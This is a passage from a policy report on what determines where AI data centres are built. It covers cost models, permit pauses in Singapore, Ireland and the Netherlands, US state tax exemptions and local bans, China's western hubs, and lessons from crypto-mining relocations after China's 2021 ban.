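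McKinsey's *Colocation data centers*, which also models a 100-megawatt AI site, seems at first to contradict the Carnegie study because it finds that electricity is the largest single source of cost differences. It compares the Beijing and Shanghai area, Northern Virginia, Singapore, northern Sweden and London. Building and running the site costs about $200 per megawatt-hour used in the Chinese cities and close to $380 in London. Electricity prices explain nearly 60 percent of that gap.

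The main reason for the disagreement is that McKinsey left out the chips. It studied colocation, in which an operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. Electricity is 55 percent of the operator's costs in the Chinese case, but the share is much smaller when the chips are included. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt American site costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including the chips. Its assumptions about prices and usage imply that electricity accounts for about $590,000 of that, or 7 percent. The share would rise to a little over 8 percent if the chips stayed in use for seven years, and fall below 5 percent if they stayed in use for only three.

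The cost of electricity matters a great deal to a data-centre landlord and much less to a company that has to pay for the chips. It also matters more where chips are less efficient. McKinsey points out that Chinese data centres generally can't get the best chips because of export controls, so they need more energy for each unit of computing, which reverses China's cost advantage. McKinsey agrees with Carnegie about speed, saying that data-centre companies often value a faster schedule more than a lower cost. It puts the average wait for a grid connection at more than four years.

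Newkirk and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, provide the most direct test. They modelled AI training sites across the continental United States and compared a grid connection with three ways of generating power on site: gas turbines and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. One solar design runs the whole site on direct current, which panels, batteries and chips all use, so it avoids the losses from converting power to alternating current and back. For each option, the researchers counted the price of energy and the value of the computing the company would lose while waiting for power.

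The direct-current design was rarely the cheapest on energy price alone. It saved 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18 percent, compared with the ordinary solar design, which implies that it still cost around 41 cents on average. Epoch AI puts American grid power at 8.34 cents. But once Newkirk and colleagues counted the computing lost to delays, the direct-current design was the best option in 85 percent of locations, and in 55 percent if gas power could be delivered faster. So it could make sense to pay about five times the grid price to avoid the queue.

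This strongly supports Carnegie's claim about speed, but the support is not entirely independent because both models place a high value on an hour of computing. If that value fell, speed would matter less in both. Newkirk and colleagues also compared only American sites, so their results don't show whether a company would choose Texas over Finland.

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares the cost of a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and in the United States and finds that the totals are similar. Energy was cheaper in the United States, despite the Gulf's reputation, but construction cost more there and permits took longer. The comparison leaves out the wait for a grid connection because there was too little data. The paper concludes that low costs can't explain American companies' interest in the UAE, but that subsidies, business opportunities or a wish to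 insure against American delays might. The last of these fits the Carnegie account well.

Records of where companies build are consistent with all of this but don't settle it. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) covers 5,105 existing and planned American sites. From 2023 to 2025, Virginia led with about 30 new data centres a year. For 2028 to 2030, companies have announced an average of 155 a year in Texas, and the sites announced nationwide are in places just over a quarter as densely populated as earlier ones. Many of these projects will never open, since their combined electricity use in 2030 would be several times higher than in other forecasts.

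Companies may be moving data centres to Texas to escape Virginia's crowded grid, or simply to cut costs, since rural Texas has abundant gas and cheap land. Pan Fang, whose study of data-centre locations featured in a column on EnergyCapitalHTX, favours the cost explanation. For cloud companies, he says, location is "a question of cost before geography". The two explanations are hard to separate by looking at where American data centres are built, because the places that connect them quickly are often cheap places to run them. Companies' responses to state tax changes and construction bans are better evidence.

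### Training and inference

None of these models compares training with inference, although the assumptions that matter most apply differently to each. The Carnegie site is used for training while its chips are new and for inference as they age. McKinsey uses a blend of the two, and Newkirk and colleagues model only training.

For training, the Carnegie assumption of equal revenue is reasonable. A finished model is worth the same whether the developer trained it in Texas or in Abu Dhabi, so the comparison between sites depends on costs and time. Time probably matters more than it does in the Carnegie model, because a delay in training delays everything the developer sells afterwards. A training site also needs a large, steady power supply and equipment to absorb sudden swings in demand. According to Newkirk and colleagues, the machines draw 70 to 80 percent of their maximum power for months,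 but their demand can jump or fall together within milliseconds. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) describes the result as a shift from scattered data centres near users to dense clusters of AI sites.

Inference can earn more in some places than in others. Most AI services can tolerate the delay from a distant data centre, but McKinsey still expects much of the new inference capacity to go near large groups of users with good fibre connections, and cites this to explain why London attracts investment despite its expensive power. Customers such as hospitals and trading firms may pay extra for a nearby site, and data laws may require one. If a nearby site raises revenue by even 5 percent, the gain is worth more in the Carnegie model than opening a year earlier.

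A country with few AI customers therefore has to attract data centres mainly with speed and power, and it can lose that advantage as soon as another country shortens its queue. A country with many customers has a more lasting advantage, because customers don't move so easily.

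## Do tax breaks, permits and building bans move data centres?

Governments have changed the taxes and rules for data centres often enough to show how companies respond. Refusing permits or grid connections stops new projects locally, sometimes for years. Tax breaks have less effect, and much of that effect is to move projects between neighbouring states. Both conclusions are somewhat uncertain because demand grew so fast after 2019 that almost any market with spare power would have expanded, whatever its neighbours did.

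Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam all set their limits between 2019 and 2021, before the AI boom, when most new data centres served ordinary cloud customers. Those customers often want their machines close by. The three cases may therefore understate how far away a company would build a site for AI training.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 without passing a law. According to a trade-press history on BeBeez, companies discovered the pause when they could no longer get permits, and the government acknowledged it only in late 2020. The concern was electricity use. Singapore's 70 or so data centres had a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and used about 7 percent of the country's power, as Mingtiandi's *Singapore confirms data centre permit process will kick off next quarter* reported.

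Operators turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. By February 2024, the market researcher DC Byte (2024) put Johor's capacity at more than 1,500 megawatts, most of it added in the previous three years. *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, dates operators' interest to Singapore's pause on new data centres and attributes it to Johor's nearness, plentiful land and cheaper power.

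The most likely explanation for Johor's growth is that Singapore's pause sent operators there sooner than they would otherwise have gone, and that cheap land and power kept them there. Johor's 1,500 megawatts is too large to consist only of projects that Singapore turned away. If Singapore had hosted all of it, data centres would have used about a sixth of the country's electricity, which the government is unlikely to have accepted even without a pause. Johor also kept growing after Singapore reopened to applications in 2022. The 1,500 megawatts includes projects that were still under construction or at an early stage, so it isn't comparable with the 1,000 megawatts already running in Singapore.

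The data centres already in Singapore seem to have stayed. Even before the country's market reopened, the property firm Cushman & Wakefield ranked that market second in the world, behind Northern Virginia.

Singapore has since allowed new capacity in small amounts. It awarded 80 megawatts in 2023 (Caillavet, 2025, *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*). In August 2026 it provisionally allocated another 200 megawatts, split equally between four operators, and said it would review the need for a further round in 18 to 24 months. Together the two rounds equal a little over a quarter of the capacity Singapore had before it reopened.

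Singapore's conditions for the second round are strict. Withers' *Singapore's second Data Centre* (2026) lists the main ones: at least half of a site's power must come from approved green sources, the site may draw no more than 1.25 watts in total for each watt used for computing, and it must earn the top grade of a national environmental certificate. The round still drew more than 20 proposals, and Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026) reports that the winners promised to exceed the minimum. So operators will accept demanding terms for a scarce site in the right place. But these terms concern energy and don't cover the models that customers run.

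In October 2026 Singapore's parliament went further and passed a law requiring operators to hold a licence for any data centre with at least 3 megawatts of computing load, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* (2026). The law can't be applied to the data centres in Johor, which are under Malaysian jurisdiction.

### Dublin waited, then turned to gas

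In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if doing so suited the needs of the electricity system. CRU did not declare a moratorium, which it considered inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but the law firm William Fry's note *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the result as a moratorium in all but name.

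Data centres' electricity use in Ireland kept rising despite the limit on new connections, because companies could keep filling sites that were already connected. Data centres used 14 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Such a limit can take years to slow an industry that has already signed contracts for more power than it uses.

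The regulator, CRU, replaced the 2021 direction in December 2025. Under the new policy, a new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to the maximum power it asks to draw from the grid. That equipment must also sell into the wholesale electricity market, so that it supports the grid as well as the data centre. Additional renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland must meet at least 80 percent of the site's annual demand. RTÉ reports that companies have six years to get those projects running. For sites above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts), the regulator also considers location, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

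Companies are responding by planning to run data centres on gas. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) cites the regulator's analysis that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes. The regulator warned that it would be hard to find enough gas for everyone in extreme cold. Data centres are to get cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions. In November, The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026) reported that three environmental groups were challenging the policy because it lets data centres rely on fossil fuels.

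It is harder to say whether much building left Ireland. In July 2026 The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) described large computing companies as turning elsewhere. Yet Dublin still had 15 percent of the capacity in five big western European cities, compared with 18 percent each for Frankfurt and Paris. An Irish parliamentary committee also heard in September that data centres could account for about 35 percent of national electricity demand by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026), which suggests that the industry is not in retreat. Dublin's limits seem to have mostly delayed building for a long time, and to have sent some large projects to places that nobody has clearly identified.

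### Amsterdam's pause

In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres for a year. They then allowed new sites only in certain districts, capped the growth in power use and set efficiency standards. A one-year pause is hard to detect in construction figures because data centres take two years or more to build, so the new conditions probably mattered more.

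In February 2022 the Dutch government halted permits nationwide for the largest data centres for nine months. It afterwards allowed them in only two areas, around Eemshaven on the north coast and Middenmeer in the north-west, where Google and Microsoft already had large campuses. The policy directed the largest projects to places about 50 to 200 kilometres from Amsterdam, where Dutch and EU law still applied.

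### Did Virginia's tax break cause 90 percent of the building, or 30?

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world and has exempted their servers and other equipment from sales tax since 2010. To qualify, a company must usually invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The exemption saved the industry an estimated $3 million in the 2010 fiscal year and $928 million in 2023.

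The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) audits state programmes for Virginia's legislature. Its 2019 report, *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives*, estimated that the exemption had caused up to 90 percent of the economic activity at the data centres that used it.

The auditors based that number on the size of the tax saving, which equalled 21 percent of the data centres' estimated operating costs over 20 years, a very large share for an incentive. They converted the saving into a likely effect on companies' decisions using a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had developed from incentives across the country. They warned that the method left out every other influence on location. They also noted that investment had jumped each time Virginia widened the exemption, but that cloud computing was growing quickly in the same years.

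When Georgia first evaluated its own exemption in 2022, it assumed that Virginia's 90 percent figure applied there too, because too few companies had used the exemption for the tax authorities to release any data. Three years later, the evaluators had records on 34 data centres that were using the exemption or had applied for it, and a database of sites in all 50 states. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, used these to build a statistical model and estimated that 30 percent of construction was due to the exemption and the other 70 percent would have come to Georgia without it.

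Georgia's estimate of 30 percent is more believable, although it too comes from a single model. The Virginia method compared the tax saving with a company's costs, but it didn't account for whether the company could get the same saving in a neighbouring state. By 2019, 28 states had a sales-tax exemption for data centres and five more had no sales tax at all. Justice and Shepherd's model includes competing exemptions in surrounding states, and they suggest that each exemption may lose some of its effect as more states offer one. Georgia's estimate is also closer to the findings of research on incentives in general. In a 2018 review, Bartik found that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive it.

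Companies describe the exemption as much more important than that. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) reports that, without it, companies said they would build only what was "absolutely necessary" in the state and shift the rest to other markets. They had a reason to say so, since JLARC was about to advise the legislature on whether to extend the exemption. But a state could still lose some projects if it alone dropped the exemption, even though an exemption that most states offer won't win many projects for any of them. People in the industry similarly told Georgia's evaluators that the incentive may not "seal the deal", but the lack of one can "kill the deal".

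In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, losing typical state tax breaks costs an American AI site about as much as a six-month delay. A state that can connect a data centre more than six months sooner than its rivals should therefore be able to withhold those tax breaks and still attract the project.

The exemption is an expensive way to attract the remaining 30 percent, because the state also gives up tax on the 70 percent that would have come anyway. Georgia gave up $451 million in 2024 and, by Justice and Shepherd's estimate, got back about $34 million in other state taxes from the construction and operations that the exemption brought in.

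### States begin to take the money back

Virginia came close to testing the companies' warning in 2026. Its legislature ended the regular session without a budget because legislators disagreed over the exemption. The compromise in June kept the exemption and added a capped tax on data centres' electricity use (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). It is the first statewide tax of this kind, according to Taylor (2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Legislators will probably reopen the question in 2028.

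Other states have gone further. Ohio's governor has imposed a moratorium on exemptions, according to *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a defence of the exemptions by the National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group. The group argues that states rarely charge sales tax on business equipment, so ending the exemption would penalise data centres specifically. Since August 2025, Florida has limited its exemption to sites with at least 100 megawatts of computing load, which excludes small operators but still covers the kind of site that AI developers want.

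All of these changes are too recent to have visibly affected where companies build. The end of a tax break could also affect those decisions before it happens. In 2024, when Virginia's exemption was due to expire in 2035, some companies told JLARC that the date could start to influence their choices within a few years, because they consider the cost of a data centre over 15 to 20 years. Virginia's 2025 budget legislation then moved the expiry to 2050, according to Justice and Shepherd.

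### India's offer to foreign cloud companies

American states that offer tax exemptions mainly compete with each other for data centres, while India is using tax to attract them from abroad. In her February 2026 budget, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers around the world from data centres in India. They must sell to Indian customers through an Indian company, which pays tax in the usual way.

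India's tax holiday is less generous than the name suggests. It removes the risk that India would claim tax on part of a foreign cloud company's worldwide profits because the company used machines in India. The Indian company that runs the data centre still pays tax on its own income.

It is too early to say how much building the tax holiday will attract. Some of the largest commitments came before it, so it can't have caused them unless the companies expected it. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh in October 2025, and Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment in India that December. The holiday also does nothing about slow construction, which is India's main handicap in the Carnegie model.

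### China's western hubs

China's central government gives more direct instructions. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, named eight national hubs for data centres. The aim is to move work that can tolerate some delay, including AI training, from the crowded east to provinces such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. Some hubs are more than a thousand kilometres from the cities they serve.

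Large sites have gone up there, including Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in the Inner Mongolian hub. But Chinese telecom companies were building at Horinger years before the programme began, so the government was partly reinforcing a choice that cheap power had already made attractive.

Officials can order a data centre built in Gansu more easily than they can persuade a company in Shanghai to rent it. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese data centres were using only about 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus. Figures for announced or completed capacity therefore overstate how much computing the programme has moved.

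Local governments also want data centres, including in the east, which the programme was supposed to relieve. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties nationwide competing for projects and winning them from major cities, and cites experts who fear overbuilding. In the east, the coastal town of Shatian in Guangdong plans to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island. Jiashan, a county on the edge of Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre for uses that include training AI models.

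The European Union's experience shows that a government has little power over data centre construction when it controls neither the sites nor the grid. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories". Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that construction had not begun on any of the European sites. OpenAI's Abilene site, by comparison, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by that December.

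### American towns say no

Local opposition to data centres in the United States has grown as the industry has expanded. Several counties around Atlanta, including Coweta and Douglas, adopted temporary bans in 2025. Legislators in New York, Georgia and other states have since introduced bills for statewide pauses. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

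These votes can stop a particular project, but they cover a tiny part of the US, which has more than 3,000 counties. In December 2025, after the bans near Atlanta, Georgia still had 35 data centres under construction and 249 more announced.

Sometimes a city's refusal changes a data centre's design more than its location. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the land for a large data centre called Project Blue, partly because of worries about water. The company kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a design that needed much less water for cooling.

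Virginia's experience is similar on a larger scale. The three counties with the most data centres have tightened their planning rules or are considering it, while companies have projects under way in at least 15 Virginia localities, most of which had no data centres before. JLARC concluded that ending the tax exemption only in Northern Virginia would do little to reduce the state's electricity demand, because much of the growth is already happening in other counties. Some of that spread is due to cheaper land and available power rather than local resistance.

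Companies' freedom to choose where they build is part of why American projects are fast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found this speed "largely in favorable regulatory environments like Texas, not California", so a company that had to build in California might wait much longer. If enough states with favorable rules tightened them, the average American building time would rise too, though one county's ban barely affects it.

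### Short moves and border crossings

Most of the displaced construction in these cases moved a short distance. It crossed a strait from Singapore, and in Virginia it mostly moved to counties further down the same motorway. The Dutch and Chinese governments sent projects further, but kept them within their own borders.

Whether a move crosses a national border depends heavily on the country's size. Singapore is a city-state, so a company it turned away had to go abroad. Germany is much larger, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite reports that its grid backlog is sending some companies to Belgium. In the United States, companies refused in one place have many others to try. Only a nationwide ban, such as one bill in Congress proposes, would rule out every American site.

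Whether a data centre crosses a national border matters much more for safety rules than how far it moves. One that moves about 2,000 kilometres from Virginia to Texas remains under federal law, although Virginia loses the authority that comes from hosting it. Moving a few kilometres from Singapore to Johor puts a data centre under another national government. A large country can therefore let its towns and states refuse data centres without giving up much national authority over AI compute, as long as some of them still accept them. A small country that refuses data centres gives up that authority altogether, and would have to rely on its power over its market or its own companies instead.

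The bans and tax changes described here all altered the cost or speed of building, but none set requirements for the AI models inside, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether safety rules would drive data centres away. Operators competed for places in Singapore despite demanding energy standards, and most of Georgia's data centres would have come without a tax break worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This suggests that a safety rule that added only a modest cost would be unlikely to move a site that already had power, though one that delayed construction by a year might.

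## What happened when governments expelled, taxed or welcomed crypto mining?

In 2021 China, which hosted more cryptocurrency mining than any other country, banned it. Other governments have since taxed mining, rationed its electricity or welcomed it. The mining industry's movements are the clearest record of what a computing industry does when a whole country bans it, though mining is easier to move than AI compute in several ways.

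Mining is how Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies check and record transactions. Specialised machines repeat a calculation with slightly different inputs until one gets a result that meets the network's target. Whoever finds that result adds the next block of transactions to the public record and collects newly issued coins and fees. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks so that a block takes ten minutes on average, however many machines are running. The machines' combined speed is called the hashrate and is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion calculations a second.

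A winning result earns the same in Sichuan as in Texas, and no customer is waiting for it, so mining sites differ mainly in the price of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms and found that electricity made up more than 80 percent of their cash operating costs. The median firm paid $45 per megawatt-hour. Electricity is still about half the total when the cost of machines is included, using the report's upper estimate of $1.2 million per megawatt spread over four years.

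Before the ban, Chinese miners migrated each year from Xinjiang, where most of the power came from coal, to Sichuan, where the rainy season made hydropower cheap (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 percent at the start of the wet season to 61 percent at its peak.

### China's ban

Mathis (2021) reports in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* that the Chinese government announced its crackdown in May 2021 to control financial risk. The ban is close to a natural experiment because one country shut down a large part of a worldwide industry within weeks, for reasons that had little to do with the places the industry went next.

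The table shows four countries' shares of global hashrate. The August 2021 figures come mostly from Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021), and those for January 2022 from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last column is an industry estimate from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), so it is only roughly comparable with the rest.

| | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Late 2025 |
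|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 2.1% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 15.5% |

China's share of global hashrate was falling long before the ban. Global hashrate grew by almost half in 2020, so much of that early decline probably came from new machines in other countries rather than closures in China.

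The ban quickly reduced global hashrate, which fell by 38 percent in June 2021 and reached its low of 57 EH/s on June 27. By late December it was back to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a new record.

This six-month recovery probably overstates how fast the Chinese machines moved, though it is often taken as the time an expelled industry needs to move. Hashrate includes calculations by new machines as well as relocated ones, and Bitcoin's price had more than quadrupled in the year to October 2021, which gave miners everywhere a reason to buy more equipment. American hashrate had also been rising quickly before the ban could have had much effect, from 16 EH/s in January 2021 to 26 in June, and it reached 71 by the following January.

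### Why the zero was partly false

No government or company keeps a register of the world's miners. Most miners connect their machines over the internet to a pool, which combines the work of many machines and shares out the winnings. Four pools, with about 37 percent of global hashrate, gave the Cambridge researchers location totals based on their users' internet addresses.

An internet address shows where a connection appears to come from, which may not be where the machine is. In July and August 2021 the data showed no mining in China, and in September they showed 30 EH/s, or 22 percent of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thought miners were unlikely to have found or built so much hidden capacity in a month, and concluded that many had probably kept mining through the summer while hiding their location. Ireland and Germany together had 9 percent of global hashrate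 in the August data, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

But most of China's machines must have stopped, at least for a while, because total hashrate fell by 38 percent and China's share in April was 46 percent. Analysts estimate total hashrate from how quickly the network produces blocks, so a false address can't affect the estimate.

Mining has continued in China ever since. Hashrate Index estimates that China accounted for 14 percent of the world total in late 2025, and a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis (2025) cites a higher estimate of 15 to 20 percent from the data firm CryptoQuant. Another copy of the report, on GulfBase (2025), attributes the comeback to cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some energy-rich provinces.

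Beijing ended China's dominance of mining in about a month, but mining continues there five years later. By the third quarter of 2026, China's share of global hashrate had slipped to 12 percent, or about 115 EH/s, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). That is still more than the whole world's hashrate at the end of 2019, although today's machines do far more calculations with the same electricity.

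### Kazakhstan runs short of power

Kazakhstan, which borders China, legalised mining in 2020. It also capped electricity prices at 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was the main attraction for miners according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Around the World*. In the Cambridge data for August 2021, Kazakhstan had the second-highest hashrate, behind the United States. Its hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s that October.

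By then Kazakhstan's grid was short of power. Electricity use grew by more than 6 percent in a year, about three times the usual rate, according to Qazaq Green's *Mining Gambit* (2022). Mining was not the only cause, since the grid operator, KEGOC, also blamed frequent breakdowns at power plants. KEGOC began rationing power to mines, and the energy ministry proposed limiting new ones to 1 megawatt each and 100 megawatts nationwide, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021). Officials estimated that unregistered mines might be using up to twice as much electricity as registered ones (Fortune, 2021), so the state was gaining little from the boom.

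Conditions worsened for miners in January 2022, when the authorities shut down the internet for a week during political unrest, which stopped the miners' machines. On 25 January a blackout hit southern Kazakhstan and parts of two neighbouring countries, and KEGOC cut off the miners until the end of the month, The Tribune reported.

Taxes came later and were small at first. A fee of 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour took effect that January, according to PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan* (2021). That was about 0.2 cents, or roughly a tenth of the capped price. President Tokayev called the fee "negligible", and in July he signed a law that raised it and tied it to the price and source of a miner's electricity, as Cryptonewz's *Kazakh Crypto Mining Tax Hike Signed Into Law by President Tokayev* (2022) reported. According to QazMonitor, an industry association said licensed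 miners had already moved about 30 percent of their equipment.

Kazakhstan rationed power before it raised the tax, so the tax can't explain the first departures. Philpot blames the long decline since then on rationing, a requirement to sell coins through the country's financial centre, and a crackdown on illegal mines. In 2026 Kazakhstan dropped out of the top ten mining countries for the first time in years. The government recently changed its policy again, issuing a decree that offers miners tax exemptions.

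### New York's neighbours pay more

Because Kazakhstan capped electricity prices, the extra demand from crypto miners led to shortages. Miners came early to upstate New York for its cold weather and cheap hydropower. Prices could rise there, so the extra demand led to higher bills.

In *When cryptomining comes to town*, Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023) estimated how much mining added to its neighbours' electricity bills. They used the price of Bitcoin to separate the effect of mining from the many other things that affect bills. When Bitcoin rises, miners use more electricity, but households and shops have no obvious reason to change their use except that power now costs more. By comparing Bitcoin prices with each town's monthly electricity data, the researchers could estimate what bills would have been without the miners.

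The paper found that mining cost upstate households $204 million a year, an average of $88 each, and small businesses $92 million, an average of $168 each. Mining towns collected almost $40 million more in tax, about 14 percent of what their residents and businesses lost. The paper also estimated that power producers gained at least $62 million in profit, so the region as a whole lost less than its electricity customers did.

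The same researchers looked at inland China, where officials fixed electricity prices, before the ban. After miners arrived in a city, wages there fell by 10 percent and annual business investment by 19 percent compared with similar cities, which suggests that mines were taking power that other businesses needed. These estimates are surprisingly large for one industry, and they are based on 52 cities where the researchers found signs of mining.

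New York's legislature responded in 2022 with a two-year pause on permits, but only for mines that burned fossil fuels on their own site, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025). Mines that drew power from the grid, and so pushed up their neighbours' bills, could carry on. The law also ordered a study of mining's environmental effects, due in November 2023. The state still hadn't finished it a month before the pause ended in November 2024, according to the campaign group Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024).

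The best-known mine of this type, Greenidge, is in a former coal plant on the shore of Seneca Lake. The state tried to close it over its emissions, but a court let it keep operating (Offenhartz, *New York judge rejects state efforts to shutter bitcoin mine*, 2024). A year later the two sides settled, and Greenidge got its permit in return for agreeing to cut its permitted greenhouse-gas emissions by 44 percent by 2030, and its actual emissions by 25 percent (Rochester Beacon, *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle*, 2025). Even in a very mobile industry, a company with its own power plant chose to fight for its site and then accept conditions rather than move.

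### Sweden withdraws a tax break and Norway starts a register

In 2017 Sweden cut its electricity tax for data centres to compete with its Nordic neighbours. A tax board then ruled that data centres built only for crypto mining also qualified, according to the law firm Setterwalls. They paid 6 kronor in tax per megawatt-hour instead of 360 (264 in the north), based on figures in KPMG's *Sweden* (2022).

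In *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022), the Swedish National Audit Office criticised the government for introducing the tax relief for data centres on poor evidence and never evaluating it. Parliament ended the relief in July 2023, when Swedish miners were using around 150 megawatts, according to crypto.news' *Sweden to eliminate incentives for bitcoin miners, raising electricity tax by 6,000%*. The state agency Tillväxtanalys later found no strong evidence that the benefits had exceeded the costs, though it had little data.

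The tax change affected every data centre in Sweden, adding about $34 per megawatt-hour at the full rate. That would raise total costs, including machines, by nearly 40 percent for the median miner in the Cambridge survey, but by less than 3 percent for a large American AI site, based on Epoch AI's figures. A government can therefore use an electricity tax to discourage mining while barely affecting AI compute. For the same reason, cheap electricity alone won't attract much AI compute.

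Norway's government proposed ending its own reduced rate for data centres in October 2022. It later created a national register, which the trade publication DCD (2025) describes as partly intended to discourage miners. Since January 2025, operators have had to register with the telecoms regulator, though existing sites had until July. The Norwegian Government says the requirement covers data centres above 500 kilowatts. About five AI cabinets use that much power. The regulator told Datacenter Forum (2025) that the register is not a permit scheme and that operators can start work as soon as they have registered.

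Norway's ministers want to go further than registration. CryptoRank's *Norway plans crackdown on crypto mining* reports that they were considering a temporary ban on new mining data centres in autumn 2025, and that the digital minister, Karianne Tung, complained that mining uses a lot of power and creates few jobs. Norwegian hashrate has nevertheless held steady at about 16 EH/s, so registration doesn't seem to have driven miners out. It also gives officials a list of sites and operators, including AI data centres, which is far better information than the Cambridge researchers could get from internet addresses.

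### From mining to AI

After China banned crypto mining, mining companies raced to build in the United States. Some of the electrical equipment they installed now powers AI chips, as TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* describes. In one of the largest conversions, the mining company Core Scientific agreed to provide about 500 megawatts of capacity for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. It expected to earn $8.7 billion over 12 years.

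The trend accelerated in 2026. Listed mining companies cut their hashrate by about 15 percent in the first half of the year, compared with 10 percent for the whole network, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026). Their reported revenue from AI and similar computing rose by 52 percent from the first quarter to the second.

AI hosting attracts miners mainly because the income is steadier. TheEnergyMag estimates that renting out powered space for AI brings in about $175 per megawatt-hour, almost the same as mining with the newest machines. But an AI tenant may sign a lease for ten years or more, while mining income changes daily with the price of Bitcoin.

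An old mine offers an AI company little besides land and a power connection. Mining machines can run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, while AI chips need liquid cooling, fast networks and backup power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites an estimate of $9 million per megawatt to build space for a customer's AI chips, over seven times the maximum cost of setting up a mine. American projects often wait years for a grid connection, so the mine's connection can be worth keeping even if the company replaces nearly everything attached to it.

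Fewer miners have converted to AI than trade coverage suggests. Only about 10 percent of the miners in Cambridge's newest survey had devoted any power to AI, according to a preview in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). Bitcoin also lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, so many of the missing machines are simply switched off.

These conversions are good evidence that a grid connection outlasts its first use, but weaker evidence that miners' early choices determined where AI compute went, because AI companies might have chosen places like Texas anyway. Kazakhstan also had an early lead in mining, but its miners couldn't keep their electricity supply, and the country soon lost its lead.

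### How similar is AI compute to mining?

| Feature | Bitcoin mining | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity's share of total cost | About half | About 7% |
| Capital cost per megawatt | Up to $1.2 million | $9 million for the building and power systems, about $40 million with chips |
| Moving to another country | Ship the machines to a basic building | Find or build a specialised data centre, or send the model to one with spare chips |
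| Customers | None | Businesses, governments and the public |
| Main hardware supplier | Bitmain, with 82% of the market | Nvidia, under US export controls |
| Visibility | Small, scattered mines are easy to hide | Largest sites visible from space |

The cost per megawatt matters most for how quickly an industry can leave. Miners can move more easily because the buildings they abandon are much cheaper than AI data centres. A ban on AI data centres as sudden as China's ban on crypto mining would therefore strand much more equipment, and replacement sites would probably take years to build instead of months.

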